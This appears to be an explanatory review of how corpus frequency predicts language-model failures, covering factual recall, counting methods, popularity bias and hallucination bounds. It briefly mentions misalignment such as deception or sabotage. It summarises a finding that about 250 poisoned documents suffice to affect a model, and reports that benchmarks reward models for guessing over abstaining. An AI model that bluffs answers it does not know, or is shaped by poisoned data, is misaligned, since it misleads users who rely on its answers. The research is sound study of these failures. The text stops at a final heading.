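# How well corpus frequency explains and predicts language model failures

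## What it means to explain a failure by corpus frequency

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation. Developers first train it on a body of text called its corpus. A corpus frequency explanation holds that a model fails, or behaves in some way, because of how often something appears in that corpus. For example, the corpus may contain too little of the right material or too much of the wrong kind. Researchers have offered such explanations for wrong birthdays and bad arithmetic, and also for misalignment, which means behavior that goes against what the developers intend, such as deception or sabotage. Some of these explanations predict failures that nobody has yet observed, while others only fit failures that are already known. Telling the two apart depends a good deal on what people counted.

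### Why counts might matter

Developers first split the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Post-training later uses example conversations, preferences and rewards to shape how the model behaves as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models that went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as math and code, then a stage on long documents, and then post-training.

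Each time a pattern appears in the training data, the model can update in its favor. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training partly trained models, inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, and tracked the probability of the correct completion at every step. The probability jumped after each encounter, then fell as training continued on other text. Verbatim repeats raised it more than paraphrases did, but their effect faded faster, and both ended at about the same level. On this account, a model fails to retain a rare fact because it forgets most of what it learned from one encounter before the next.

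The number of times a fact appears in the corpus is, by itself, little help in judging whether a particular model should have learned it, because the number of exposures needed depends on how the model is trained. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times, and trained small models from scratch. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the learning took place between about 10 and 100 exposures. When Lu and Zhang switched to coarser 4-bit arithmetic, the same model needed 1.52 times as many exposures for the same recall, although its overall error in predicting text rose by only about 2 percent.

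### One word for six quantities

"Frequency" can mean the number of documents that mention an entity, such as a person or a place, or the number that mention two entities together. When the two entities are the subject of a question and its answer, the second number is called the relevant document count. Task frequency is how often the corpus illustrates a kind of task, such as a particular cipher. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, apart from the question. Anyone counting documents also has to choose between their absolute number and their share of the corpus.

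Different measures of frequency can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone asks a model where the composer Ilse Marrand and the chemist Tomas Reld were born. Marrand is mentioned in 50,000 documents, most of them concert listings, and three of them name her birthplace, the hamlet of Torvey. Reld appears in 40 documents, of which 30 give his birthplace, London.

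| Quantity | Marrand | Reld | Harder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the person | 50,000 | 40 | Reld |
| Co-occurrence of person and birthplace | 3 | 30 | Marrand |
| Output probability of the answer | low | high | Marrand |
| Task frequency (giving a birthplace) | high | high | no difference |

Suppose developers train a second model on a corpus ten times as large that contains nothing new about either person. Both questions are as hard as before if difficulty depends on the absolute number of mentions, but harder if it depends on their share of the corpus. Whichever question the model gets wrong, someone can afterwards pick a quantity that seems to have predicted the error.

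*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) expresses part of this as a formula. Let π(k) be the share of occurrences that belong to an item k, and π(t | k) the share of k's occurrences that come with a task t. The prior weight of the pair is π(k, t) = π(k) · π(t | k). For Marrand, π(k) is large and π(t | k) is tiny. In this framework, the danger is a "shortcut", a wrong item that occurs with the task more often than the right item does.

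It is less settled whether the absolute number of relevant texts or their share of the corpus matters more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 malicious documents had a similar effect in corpora of 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, which suggests that the absolute number matters. Share seems to matter more where texts contradict each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on both correct solutions and solutions built on a coherent false system preferred the false system in 72 percent of test pairs when it made up 60 percent of the material, and in 90 percent when it made up 80 percent. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also reports thresholds in the share of the training mixture, so contradiction between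 texts is probably not the only reason share matters.

### How researchers count

Counting how often a corpus mentions an entity is hard because one entity can have several names and one name can refer to several entities. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of the Buffalo Bills, a football team that documents also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", while "Buffalo" can also mean a city or an animal. Entity linking uses the surrounding words to match each mention to a unique identifier in a database. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, linked 2.1 terabytes of text, and about 60 percent of the documents they sampled were at least somewhat relevant to the question. Gottesman and colleagues also used Wikipedia's own hyperlinks and software that resolves phrases like "the team".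 Their precision stayed above 97 percent, whereas the precision of a plain search for all of an entity's names, ignoring capitals, dropped to 27 percent as it returned more text. With these annotations, they found that how often the subject and answer appeared together tracked accuracy more closely than mentions of either one, or page views. But the annotation took five days on eight high-end processors, for a corpus less than a thousandth the size of Olmo 3's.

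For larger corpora, researchers mostly count exact strings. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and the last. The index covers 5 trillion tokens, and a count can take under 20 milliseconds. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses a similar index to 44 percent of the size of the text and covers 46 terabytes. *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that in the original infini-gram, a leading space or a capital letter changes the count, and two terms count as co-occurring only within a window of 1,000 tokens. Counts of documents also differ from how often the model sees them in training, because developers repeat some of their data. The Olmo 3 recipe, for example, shows the model higher-quality text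 more often.

The frequency of a task is even harder to count, because nobody labels the tasks in a corpus. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead counted phrases that usually go with a task. In C4, a public web corpus, "in alphabetical order" occurs 95,492 times and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, so they estimate that the first task is roughly 150 times as common as the second. They acknowledge that this estimate is rough, because writers often sort things alphabetically without mentioning it.

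All of this requires a corpus that outsiders can search. The developers of the strongest models do not publish theirs, so researchers use stand-ins for frequency. One is popularity, usually measured by Wikipedia page views. Another is the log probability that a different model assigns to a text. McCoy and colleagues, for example, used the older GPT-2 to estimate output probability for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

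Popularity, measured by page views, is an imperfect stand-in for corpus frequency. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the log probabilities that 22 models assigned to entity names. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with counts of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The correlation was 0.76 overall but only 0.10 among rare entities. Some of that contrast arises because they kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type, and any measure that separates famous entities from obscure ones will do well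 on such a mixture. Still, people most like to invoke frequency for obscure entities, and page views carry very little information about which of two obscure entities appears more often.

### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is a positive correlation between accuracy and some count. It is easy to obtain and often suggestive, but rare things differ from common ones in many other ways that could also affect accuracy.

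A correlation that survives controls is better. McCoy and colleagues, for example, put the length of the text and its number of tokens into the same regression as its probability, to check that long or awkward sentences were not doing the work. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, went about it more formally. They drew a graph of what they took to influence what, and estimated the effect of a statistic X on a prediction Y with

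P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z),

where "do(X)" means setting X by hand and Z stands for the confounders, variables that affect both X and Y. In words: compare cases that share the same z, then average over all values of z. For BERT-base, an early model from Google, an answer's being the one that co-occurs most with the subject raised the chance of the model's choosing it by about 18.5 percentage points. The estimate is only as good as the graph. Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of such studies, and no amount of data of the same kind will reveal it.

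Fixing a prediction in advance guards against a different mistake, choosing the count after seeing the failure. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from the training objective and then tested them on eleven tasks. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) sets a stricter standard for success. It proposes that at one stage of training a model behaves roughly like a table of which word follows which. Before building that table, the paper specifies that it must correctly predict the model's behavior on every grammar test not already excluded. An advance prediction can still come true for the wrong reason if the count correlates with another factor that causes the failure.

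The best evidence that corpus frequency causes a failure comes from changing the training data. In counterfactual retraining, researchers train a second model on a changed corpus to see what the change causes, as Kandpal and colleagues did by deleting documents. Experiments by Chang and by Lu and Zhang instead add data, in the form of invented facts. Hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model twice, so most interventions use smaller models, and applying their results to larger ones assumes that they generalize. Researchers can try to get some of the same information without a second training run by using influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

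### Rival explanations

Some failures have little to do with corpus frequency and may occur because the computation is hard. Multiplying two three-digit numbers, for example, takes many steps whatever the corpus contains. A fair test of frequency has to compare tasks that require the same steps. McCoy and colleagues therefore paired the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, (9/5)x + 32, with (7/5)x + 31, which has the same form but no special use.

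Retrieval may also fail. A model can have encoded a fact, in the sense that it completes the sentence in a context like the original text, and still not recall it when the question is worded differently or asked from another direction. From outside, this failure looks the same as one where the model never encoded the fact.

Post-training can also teach a model to hedge, refuse or answer in a certain style. If an error is absent before post-training and present afterwards, the pretraining corpus alone cannot account for it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models before and after post-training, and for three base models it also tracks the change through checkpoints that developers saved after each post-training stage.

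The prompt also affects accuracy. McCoy and colleagues found that both models they tested multiplied with significantly different accuracy depending on whether the same numbers were written as digits or as words in alternating capitals. Context can also remove a frequency effect. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examined whether models distinguish the senses of "may" and "must", such as permission and likelihood. The models' behavior correlated with how common each sense is only when the sentence gave no helpful clues.

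### A trend, a single failure and its cause

Even a good frequency explanation may be less useful than people want. Average trends are the easiest thing to predict, and they have exceptions. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests grammar with common and very rare words. On one passive construction, accuracy across seven models fell from 80.4 to 65.8 percent as the words got rarer. On causatives, accuracy barely changed, from 73.8 to 74.1 percent, when the test compared sentence probabilities, but it fell by 9.2 points when the test used yes-or-no questions. Individual facts follow the trend even less closely. Gottesman and colleagues found that their model learned 8 percent of the facts that appeared one to ten times in a stretch of training, and lost 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

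Finding the cause of a single failure is harder still, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model answers 30 percent of questions correctly when ten documents support the answer and 70 percent when a thousand do. Despite this strong trend, someone who predicts failure for every rare fact and success for every common one will be wrong 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that the trend is entirely causal and that extra documents never hurt. Out of 100 questions about rare facts, the model fails 70, and it would still have failed 30 of those with a thousand documents each. Rarity therefore made the difference in the other 40 failures, but those 40 cannot be identified from document counts alone.

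## How often a fact appears and whether a model can recall it

Kandpal and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that models get facts wrong because those facts are rare. They found that models answered a question far more accurately when more training documents were relevant to it, and they supported this finding with a retraining experiment.

### The counting and the trend

For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker over five corpora to list the documents that mention each entity, then looked for documents that appeared on both lists. The questions came from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When a question mentioned several entities, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. They dropped questions with no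 relevant documents because the linker had probably made a mistake, so their results do not cover facts missing from the corpus.

The count of relevant documents is noisy. Kandpal's team read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents had enough information to answer the question, 27 percent had something relevant but not enough, and the rest had nothing useful. A count of ten relevant documents therefore includes only about three that give the answer. Random noise usually weakens a measured relationship, so the real link between documents and accuracy may be stronger than the measured one.

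Each prompt contained only four sample questions with answers, followed by the test question. BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. The same trend appeared in the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a different corpus, and on Natural Questions. Model size also had a large effect on accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters, so the smaller version must have answered at least three quarters of even these questions incorrectly.

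Gottesman and colleagues found a wider gap in a billion-parameter model that they trained only on Wikipedia. The model answered 66 percent of questions correctly when the subject and answer co-occurred often in the training data, compared with 7.4 percent across the whole test.

### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Questions about obscure things might be harder for reasons unrelated to the corpus. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on a set of Natural Questions items. Five people had answered each question with the source text in front of them, and the researchers scored one person's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate.

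This means the rare questions were not confusing or badly worded, and if anything they were simpler. But the people answering them were reading the answers off a page, while the models had to produce them from memory. Without the page, people would presumably also do worse on obscure questions.

People and models are better compared when both have the page. When the researchers put the right Wikipedia passage into the prompt, GPT-Neo's accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare questions. With the passage, its accuracy fell as the number of relevant documents increased, as people's accuracy had. Supplying three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search also improved accuracy at every document count, even though the paragraphs might not contain the answer. So the models could handle rare questions when given relevant text, but had trouble supplying the facts themselves.

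### Taking the documents away

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the link by counterfactual retraining. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. Then they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of counts (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining documents. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models hardly differed on questions that originally had few, because both did badly.

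This is good evidence that a model's recall of common facts depends on the documents that contain them, but the experiment has weaknesses. The deletions removed about 30 percent of C4. Each model went through its corpus once, so the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. To account for this, Kandpal's team looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would affect those too. A third model, trained with a random 30 percent of C4 missing, would have separated the two effects. The samples were also small. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

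A more basic limit is that deletion compares many documents with none, so it does not show that 10,000 documents work better than 1,000, or that a model would have recalled a rare fact if more people had written about it. Lu and Zhang partly address this with invented biographies, because they chose how many times each person appeared, but their models were much smaller.

### From the trend to a single answer

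Suppose someone uses BLOOM-176B's results to predict individual answers to 100 rare questions, with about 10 relevant documents each, and 100 common ones, with about 10,000 each. The model answers 25 of the rare questions and 55 of the common ones correctly. Predicting that it will fail every rare question and answer every common one correctly is right for 75 rare questions and 55 common ones, or 65 percent of the total. Always predicting failure, which requires no knowledge of the corpus, is right for 75 rare questions and 45 common ones, or 60 percent.

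In this example, a thousandfold difference in the number of relevant documents more than doubles the model's accuracy, but using that number improves predictions of whether the model will answer correctly by 5 percentage points. The correlation between a fact being common and the model answering correctly is only about 0.31. The example also overstates how well document counts predict correct answers, because it leaves out all the questions with a few hundred relevant documents, for which the count is less informative.

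Counts are better for predicting how many answers will be wrong. For example, BLOOM-176B will probably miss about 750 out of 1,000 rare questions of this kind. A formula also gives a minimum error rate for monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data, but neither estimate can be used to identify which questions the model will miss.

### Which count predicts best

Individual predictions might improve with a better choice of what to count. Kandpal and colleagues compared three counts: documents that mention the subject, documents that mention the answer, and documents that mention both. All three correlated with accuracy overall, but the two single-entity counts no longer did among questions with fewer than five relevant documents. The researchers argue that famous entities co-occur with more things, so a count of one entity predicts accuracy only because it correlates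 with the count of both. But accuracy is low throughout these low-count questions, which leaves less variation for any count to predict.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared similar quantities in six newer models, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and several Llama and Qwen models. They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured co-occurrence by counting Wikipedia articles, and popularity by counting the language editions of Wikipedia that have a page on the entity. To separate the three quantities, they calculated each one's partial correlation with accuracy, which is the correlation that remains after removing whatever the other two explain. Each cell below gives the lowest and highest value across models.

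| Question | Co-occurrence | Popularity of subject | Popularity of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 0.08 to 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.32 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Performer of a song | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Birthplace of a player | 0.07 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.32 |

Co-occurrence was the strongest of the three in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, which supports Kandpal's choice. But the correlation never rose above 0.39, not much higher than in the BLOOM example, so the best available count leaves most of the difference between right and wrong answers unexplained.

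Wikipedia is only a stand-in for these models' training corpora, and a better count might correlate more strongly. It is probably a tolerable one, though. When Kandpal's team counted relevant documents for the same questions in Wikipedia and in four larger corpora, the rank correlations between the counts were 0.87 to 0.91.

The basketball questions show how a count can predict correct answers even if the model never learned the facts. Wikipedia seldom mentions a player and a birthplace together. The median was three articles for the questions that ChatGPT got right and one for those it got wrong. For the two weaker models, the best predictor was how well known the city was. Guessing may explain this, since a model that guesses big cities will be right about players who were born in them. ChatGPT often repeated cities in its wrong answers, only 13 percent of which were distinct.

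Two facts with the same co-occurrence count can also differ in how much else the corpus contains about their subjects. Ni and colleagues grouped questions by co-occurrence count and then, within each group, divided the count by the subject's popularity. Accuracy was higher where this ratio was higher. Three documents about a person's birthplace help more when the corpus contains little else about the person than when the person is famous for something else. The invented composer Ilse Marrand illustrates this. The finding suggests that both the count and the ratio matter.

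Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models about each of 14,672 facts under the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and under other names that lead to the same article. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym, an actor. It got the footballer José García Castro's sport wrong under that name but right under his other name, "Pepillo II". Across 13 models, changes of spelling or punctuation did little harm, while abbreviations and alternative names often changed whether the answer was correct.

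For ten of these models, Nishida and colleagues could count names in the training corpus or a sample of it. They compared how often the corpus mentions an entity under any name with how often it uses the particular name in the question. With the count of the particular name held constant, the entity's total count had partial correlations with accuracy of about 0.06 to 0.20. The count of the particular name added little when the question used the article title, and somewhat more when it used another name. For questions using those other names, the count of the particular name was the better predictor in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, with a partial correlation of 0.11 against 0.07 for the total. So models share some, but not all, of what they learn between names. The number of documents about Guetta cannot explain why the same model recalls Guetta's occupation under one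 name and not the other. Rare facts in particular are often encoded without being easy to recall.

### Answers that follow co-occurrence

Frequent co-occurrence helps a model only if the right answer is the one that co-occurs often with the subject. Elazar and colleagues tested whether models choose the answer that appears most often with the subject, regardless of the question. For example, Paris appears in the corpus with France about ten times as often as with Germany. A model that completes both "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of" with "France" is relying on co-occurrence and ignoring the rest of the sentence. The researchers wrote 194 altered sentence patterns like the second one, covering 35 relations, and used them to estimate how co-occurrence affects 32 models from the BERT generation.

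The 18.5-point effect in BERT-base was consistent across training runs, averaging 17.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6 in 25 versions of the model that differed only in their random starting point and data order. Models with random parameters and no training showed almost no effect. In the trained models, the effect varied widely between relations. It was close to zero for a person's occupation and 1.9 points for place of birth, but about 58 points for capitals and for manufacturers. A diagnosis that fits questions about manufacturers may therefore not apply to questions about birthplaces.

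The training method mattered too. Elazar's team trained RoBERTa on the same text as BERT. In RoBERTa, co-occurrence with the subject had an effect of only 5.8 points. A different statistic, which answer appears most often with the sentence's wording, had an effect of 16.6 points, compared with 12.4 in BERT-base. Because the corpus was the same, corpus counts alone could not have predicted how much each model would rely on each statistic.

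### What models answer when they are wrong

A frequency explanation would be stronger if it also predicted which wrong answer a model gives. The natural prediction is that a model that does not know the right answer gives a more famous one. Ni and colleagues report that 44 to 79 percent of the wrong answers from their five open models were more famous than the right answer.

A model that picked wrong directors at random from those in the test would choose someone more popular than the right director more than half the time, because the right answers to missed questions tend to be less popular than average. For films and songs, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 44 to 64 percent of errors, which is about what random picking would produce. Only the errors on basketball players' birthplaces, at 69 to 79 percent, show a clear preference for famous answers. ChatGPT's wrong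 answers on films tended to be less popular than the right ones. The median wrong director had pages in 5 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 21 for the median right one.

The prediction works best where the models recall the fewest facts and a famous answer is an obvious guess. For example, a big city is a sensible guess for a birthplace, but no guess is as sensible for the director of an obscure film.

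Counts can identify errors much more accurately once the model has answered. Ni and colleagues counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. Using this number alone, they could tell right answers from wrong ones 88 percent of the time for films, 87 percent for songs and 62 percent for birthplaces, in samples where neither right nor wrong answers made up more than three quarters. Using the model's own probability for its answer gave 82, 81 and 69 percent. This is a different task from the BLOOM example, so the higher figures for films and songs are not directly comparable with the 65 percent there. If Wikipedia never mentions a film and a person together, that person probably did not direct the film. The method is useful for checking facts, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the error from the training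 data.

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change how famous the wrong options are without changing the question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* describes a benchmark that does this. In its hardest version, the popularity of the option a model chose correlated at −0.89 with being right. Even on questions the models had already answered correctly without options, 99.8 percent of their errors in this version were choices of an option more popular than the right one.

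Neither number is very informative, because all three wrong options in this version are more popular than the right one by design, so a model that chose at random would produce nearly the same result. Accuracy is more informative, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers on one set of 874 questions, each of which keeps the same right answer throughout.

| Model | Wrong options at random | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
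|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

When every wrong option was very famous, accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points for the two stronger models but did not fall for the four small open models. The small models did lose 3 to 6 points when one wrong option was very famous and two were moderately famous. The paper suggests that when all the wrong options are very famous, some are so far off the topic that they are easy to rule out. The effect of famous names therefore seems real but modest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got 35 percent of these questions wrong with random options and 41 percent wrong with famous ones.

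The same paper reports that about 29 percent of errors in the hardest version occurred on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. This does not by itself prove that famous options do harm, because some answers also changed from wrong to right when the options were famous. The four small models in the table were slightly more accurate with famous options than with obscure ones, so for them more answers must have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. When the right choice was "None of the above", models picked the most famous name 34 percent of the time and the right choice 11 percent. If they had spread their errors evenly over the three names, they would have picked each about 30 percent of the time.

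### Newer models

Kandpal and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve the problem of rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. By extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, millions of times more than BLOOM-176B has. The estimate assumes that only size changes. Gottesman and colleagues compared models of about the same size and found that OLMo-1B answered 10.4 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while its successor, OLMo-2-1B, answered 13.9 percent. Their own Wikipedia model trailed OLMo-2-1B mostly on rare facts, so better training can evidently improve recall of them at a fixed size.

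Popularity still made a difference in models tested in 2026. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they could about an entity, then checked how many reference facts from Wikipedia and other web pages appeared in the list. They measured popularity by the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the percentage of reference facts that each model produced in June 2026, with 200 entities in each group.

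| Model | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 |

For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, most of the rise came between the middle group and the most popular one, which contains only the top 5 percent of entities. Llama 4 Scout showed no clear trend, but it produced so few facts about entities in any group that popularity could make little difference.

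Some of the rise may come from the prompt, which suggested listing 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that followed this advice would cover less about obscure entities even if it knew as much about them. Willingness to answer also had a large effect. In a separate test by Giordano and Razniewski, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting and produced 17 percent of the reference facts. At its highest setting, it returned 15 empty lists and produced 31 percent. The corpus was the same at both settings, yet the share of facts produced differed by about as much as it did between obscure and popular entities for GPT-5.4.

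These results use Wikidata as a stand-in for corpus counts. Mozafari and colleagues had the real counts for Olmo 3. They asked two Olmo models which of two entities was more popular, turned the answers into a ranking, and compared it with how often the corpus mentioned each entity. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Among rare entities it fell to 0.28 and 0.31, still well above the 0.10 for Wikipedia page views. The models' popularity rankings therefore carry some information about the corpus that page views lack.

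Mozafari's team concludes that the judgments follow the corpus more closely than real-world popularity. The published correlations do not quite establish this, because they compare the judgments and the page views only with the corpus, not with each other. The experiment also tested judgments about fame rather than recall of facts. A model could correctly rank one obscure chemist as more famous than another without being able to recall where either was born.

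## Formulas that predict error rates from counts

Several research groups have developed formulas that predict error rates from counts. The best known uses the number of monofacts, which are facts that a corpus mentions exactly once.

### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 statements that each give one fact. Some facts appear many times, but 200 appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 200/1,000, or 20 percent, of new statements from the same source will give facts that are not in the corpus. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and attributed it to Alan Turing.

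To see why, we can treat each of the 1,000 statements in turn as if it had just arrived. Its fact is absent from the other 999 only if that fact appears once in the full set. This is true of 200 statements, so the next statement should contain a new fact about 20 percent of the time. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. It is a share of statements, not of facts, so it could come from a few hundred absent facts or from many millions that people rarely mention.

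### From absent facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination, or plausible but false statements. The result covers arbitrary facts, which no rule could reveal, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so facts like 572 being less than 120,523 are excluded.

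The argument assumes that the model is calibrated. Among the statements it generates with a given probability, that probability must match, on average, how often they occur in real text. Such a model puts roughly as much probability on statements outside the corpus as real text does, which is 20 percent in the example. Most plausible statements outside the corpus are false, and the model has no way to pick out the true ones. Nearly all of the 20 percent therefore goes to falsehoods. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

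H ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

H is the share of the model's statements that are false, n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of monofacts divided by n. C measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. The number s describes how far falsehoods outnumber facts, with at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood. The last term allows for sampling error. At 99 percent confidence, it is about 0.2 for 1,000 documents and 0.006 for a million. With only 1,000 documents, it would cancel the entire 20 percent in the example.

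The proof also assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the corpus contains no errors, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It further assumes that the model writes without a prompt and never answers "I don't know". Real corpora and uses break most of these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala expect prompts to make hallucination more likely, but they accept that other complications, such as several facts in one document, could make it less likely.

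In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model puts on statements outside its training data. In the same idealized setting, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and any model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if it moves probability away from unseen statements.

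The true rate can be far above this lower bound. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible statements is perfectly calibrated under this definition, yet almost everything it generates is false. A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, and its miscalibration of about 20 percent in the example reduces the lower bound to zero.

Between these extremes, Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, so no general lower bound can be much higher than that rate. In the example, this model would repeat facts from the corpus 80 percent of the time and pick unseen statements at random otherwise. It reproduces monofacts as accurately as any other fact in the corpus. The bound therefore predicts errors about facts missing from the corpus, not about monofacts, which only indicate how much is missing.

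A low monofact rate does not guarantee few errors either. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet the bound gives little reason to expect them, because article titles tend to appear in many places, such as publication lists and indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these hallucinations may have other causes, such as the model's limited capacity.

### Birthdays and the reward for guessing

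Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that are asked questions and can decline to answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays are close to purely arbitrary facts. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, then a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. This assumes that people are asked about as often as the corpus mentions their birthdays. The full bound is

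error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where N is the number of training examples, S is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. The third term can matter more. For a calibrated model and S of 20 percent, the guaranteed error rate is about 8 percent with a million training examples and 18 percent with 100 million.

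The new version improves on the earlier bound for facts like birthdays. At 99 percent confidence, the earlier bound's term for how far falsehoods outnumber facts would be 300/364, or 0.82, which would leave no guaranteed errors.

Kalai and colleagues derive their result from a more general one, in which a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether statements are valid. Rare facts are only one cause of such misjudgments, and the model itself can be another. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data and attribute the difference to the model.

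Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because miscalibration of the relevant kind makes them worse at predicting text, but post-training does not have to preserve that calibration. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate, whatever the monofact rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers score them in ways that reward it. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit.

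"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models the penalty for errors in advance. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right. The arithmetic shows that current tests reward guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in deployed models this causes. Measuring that would take an experiment with different scoring in post-training. If the argument is even partly right, two models trained on the same corpus can have quite different error rates.

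### Testing the bound

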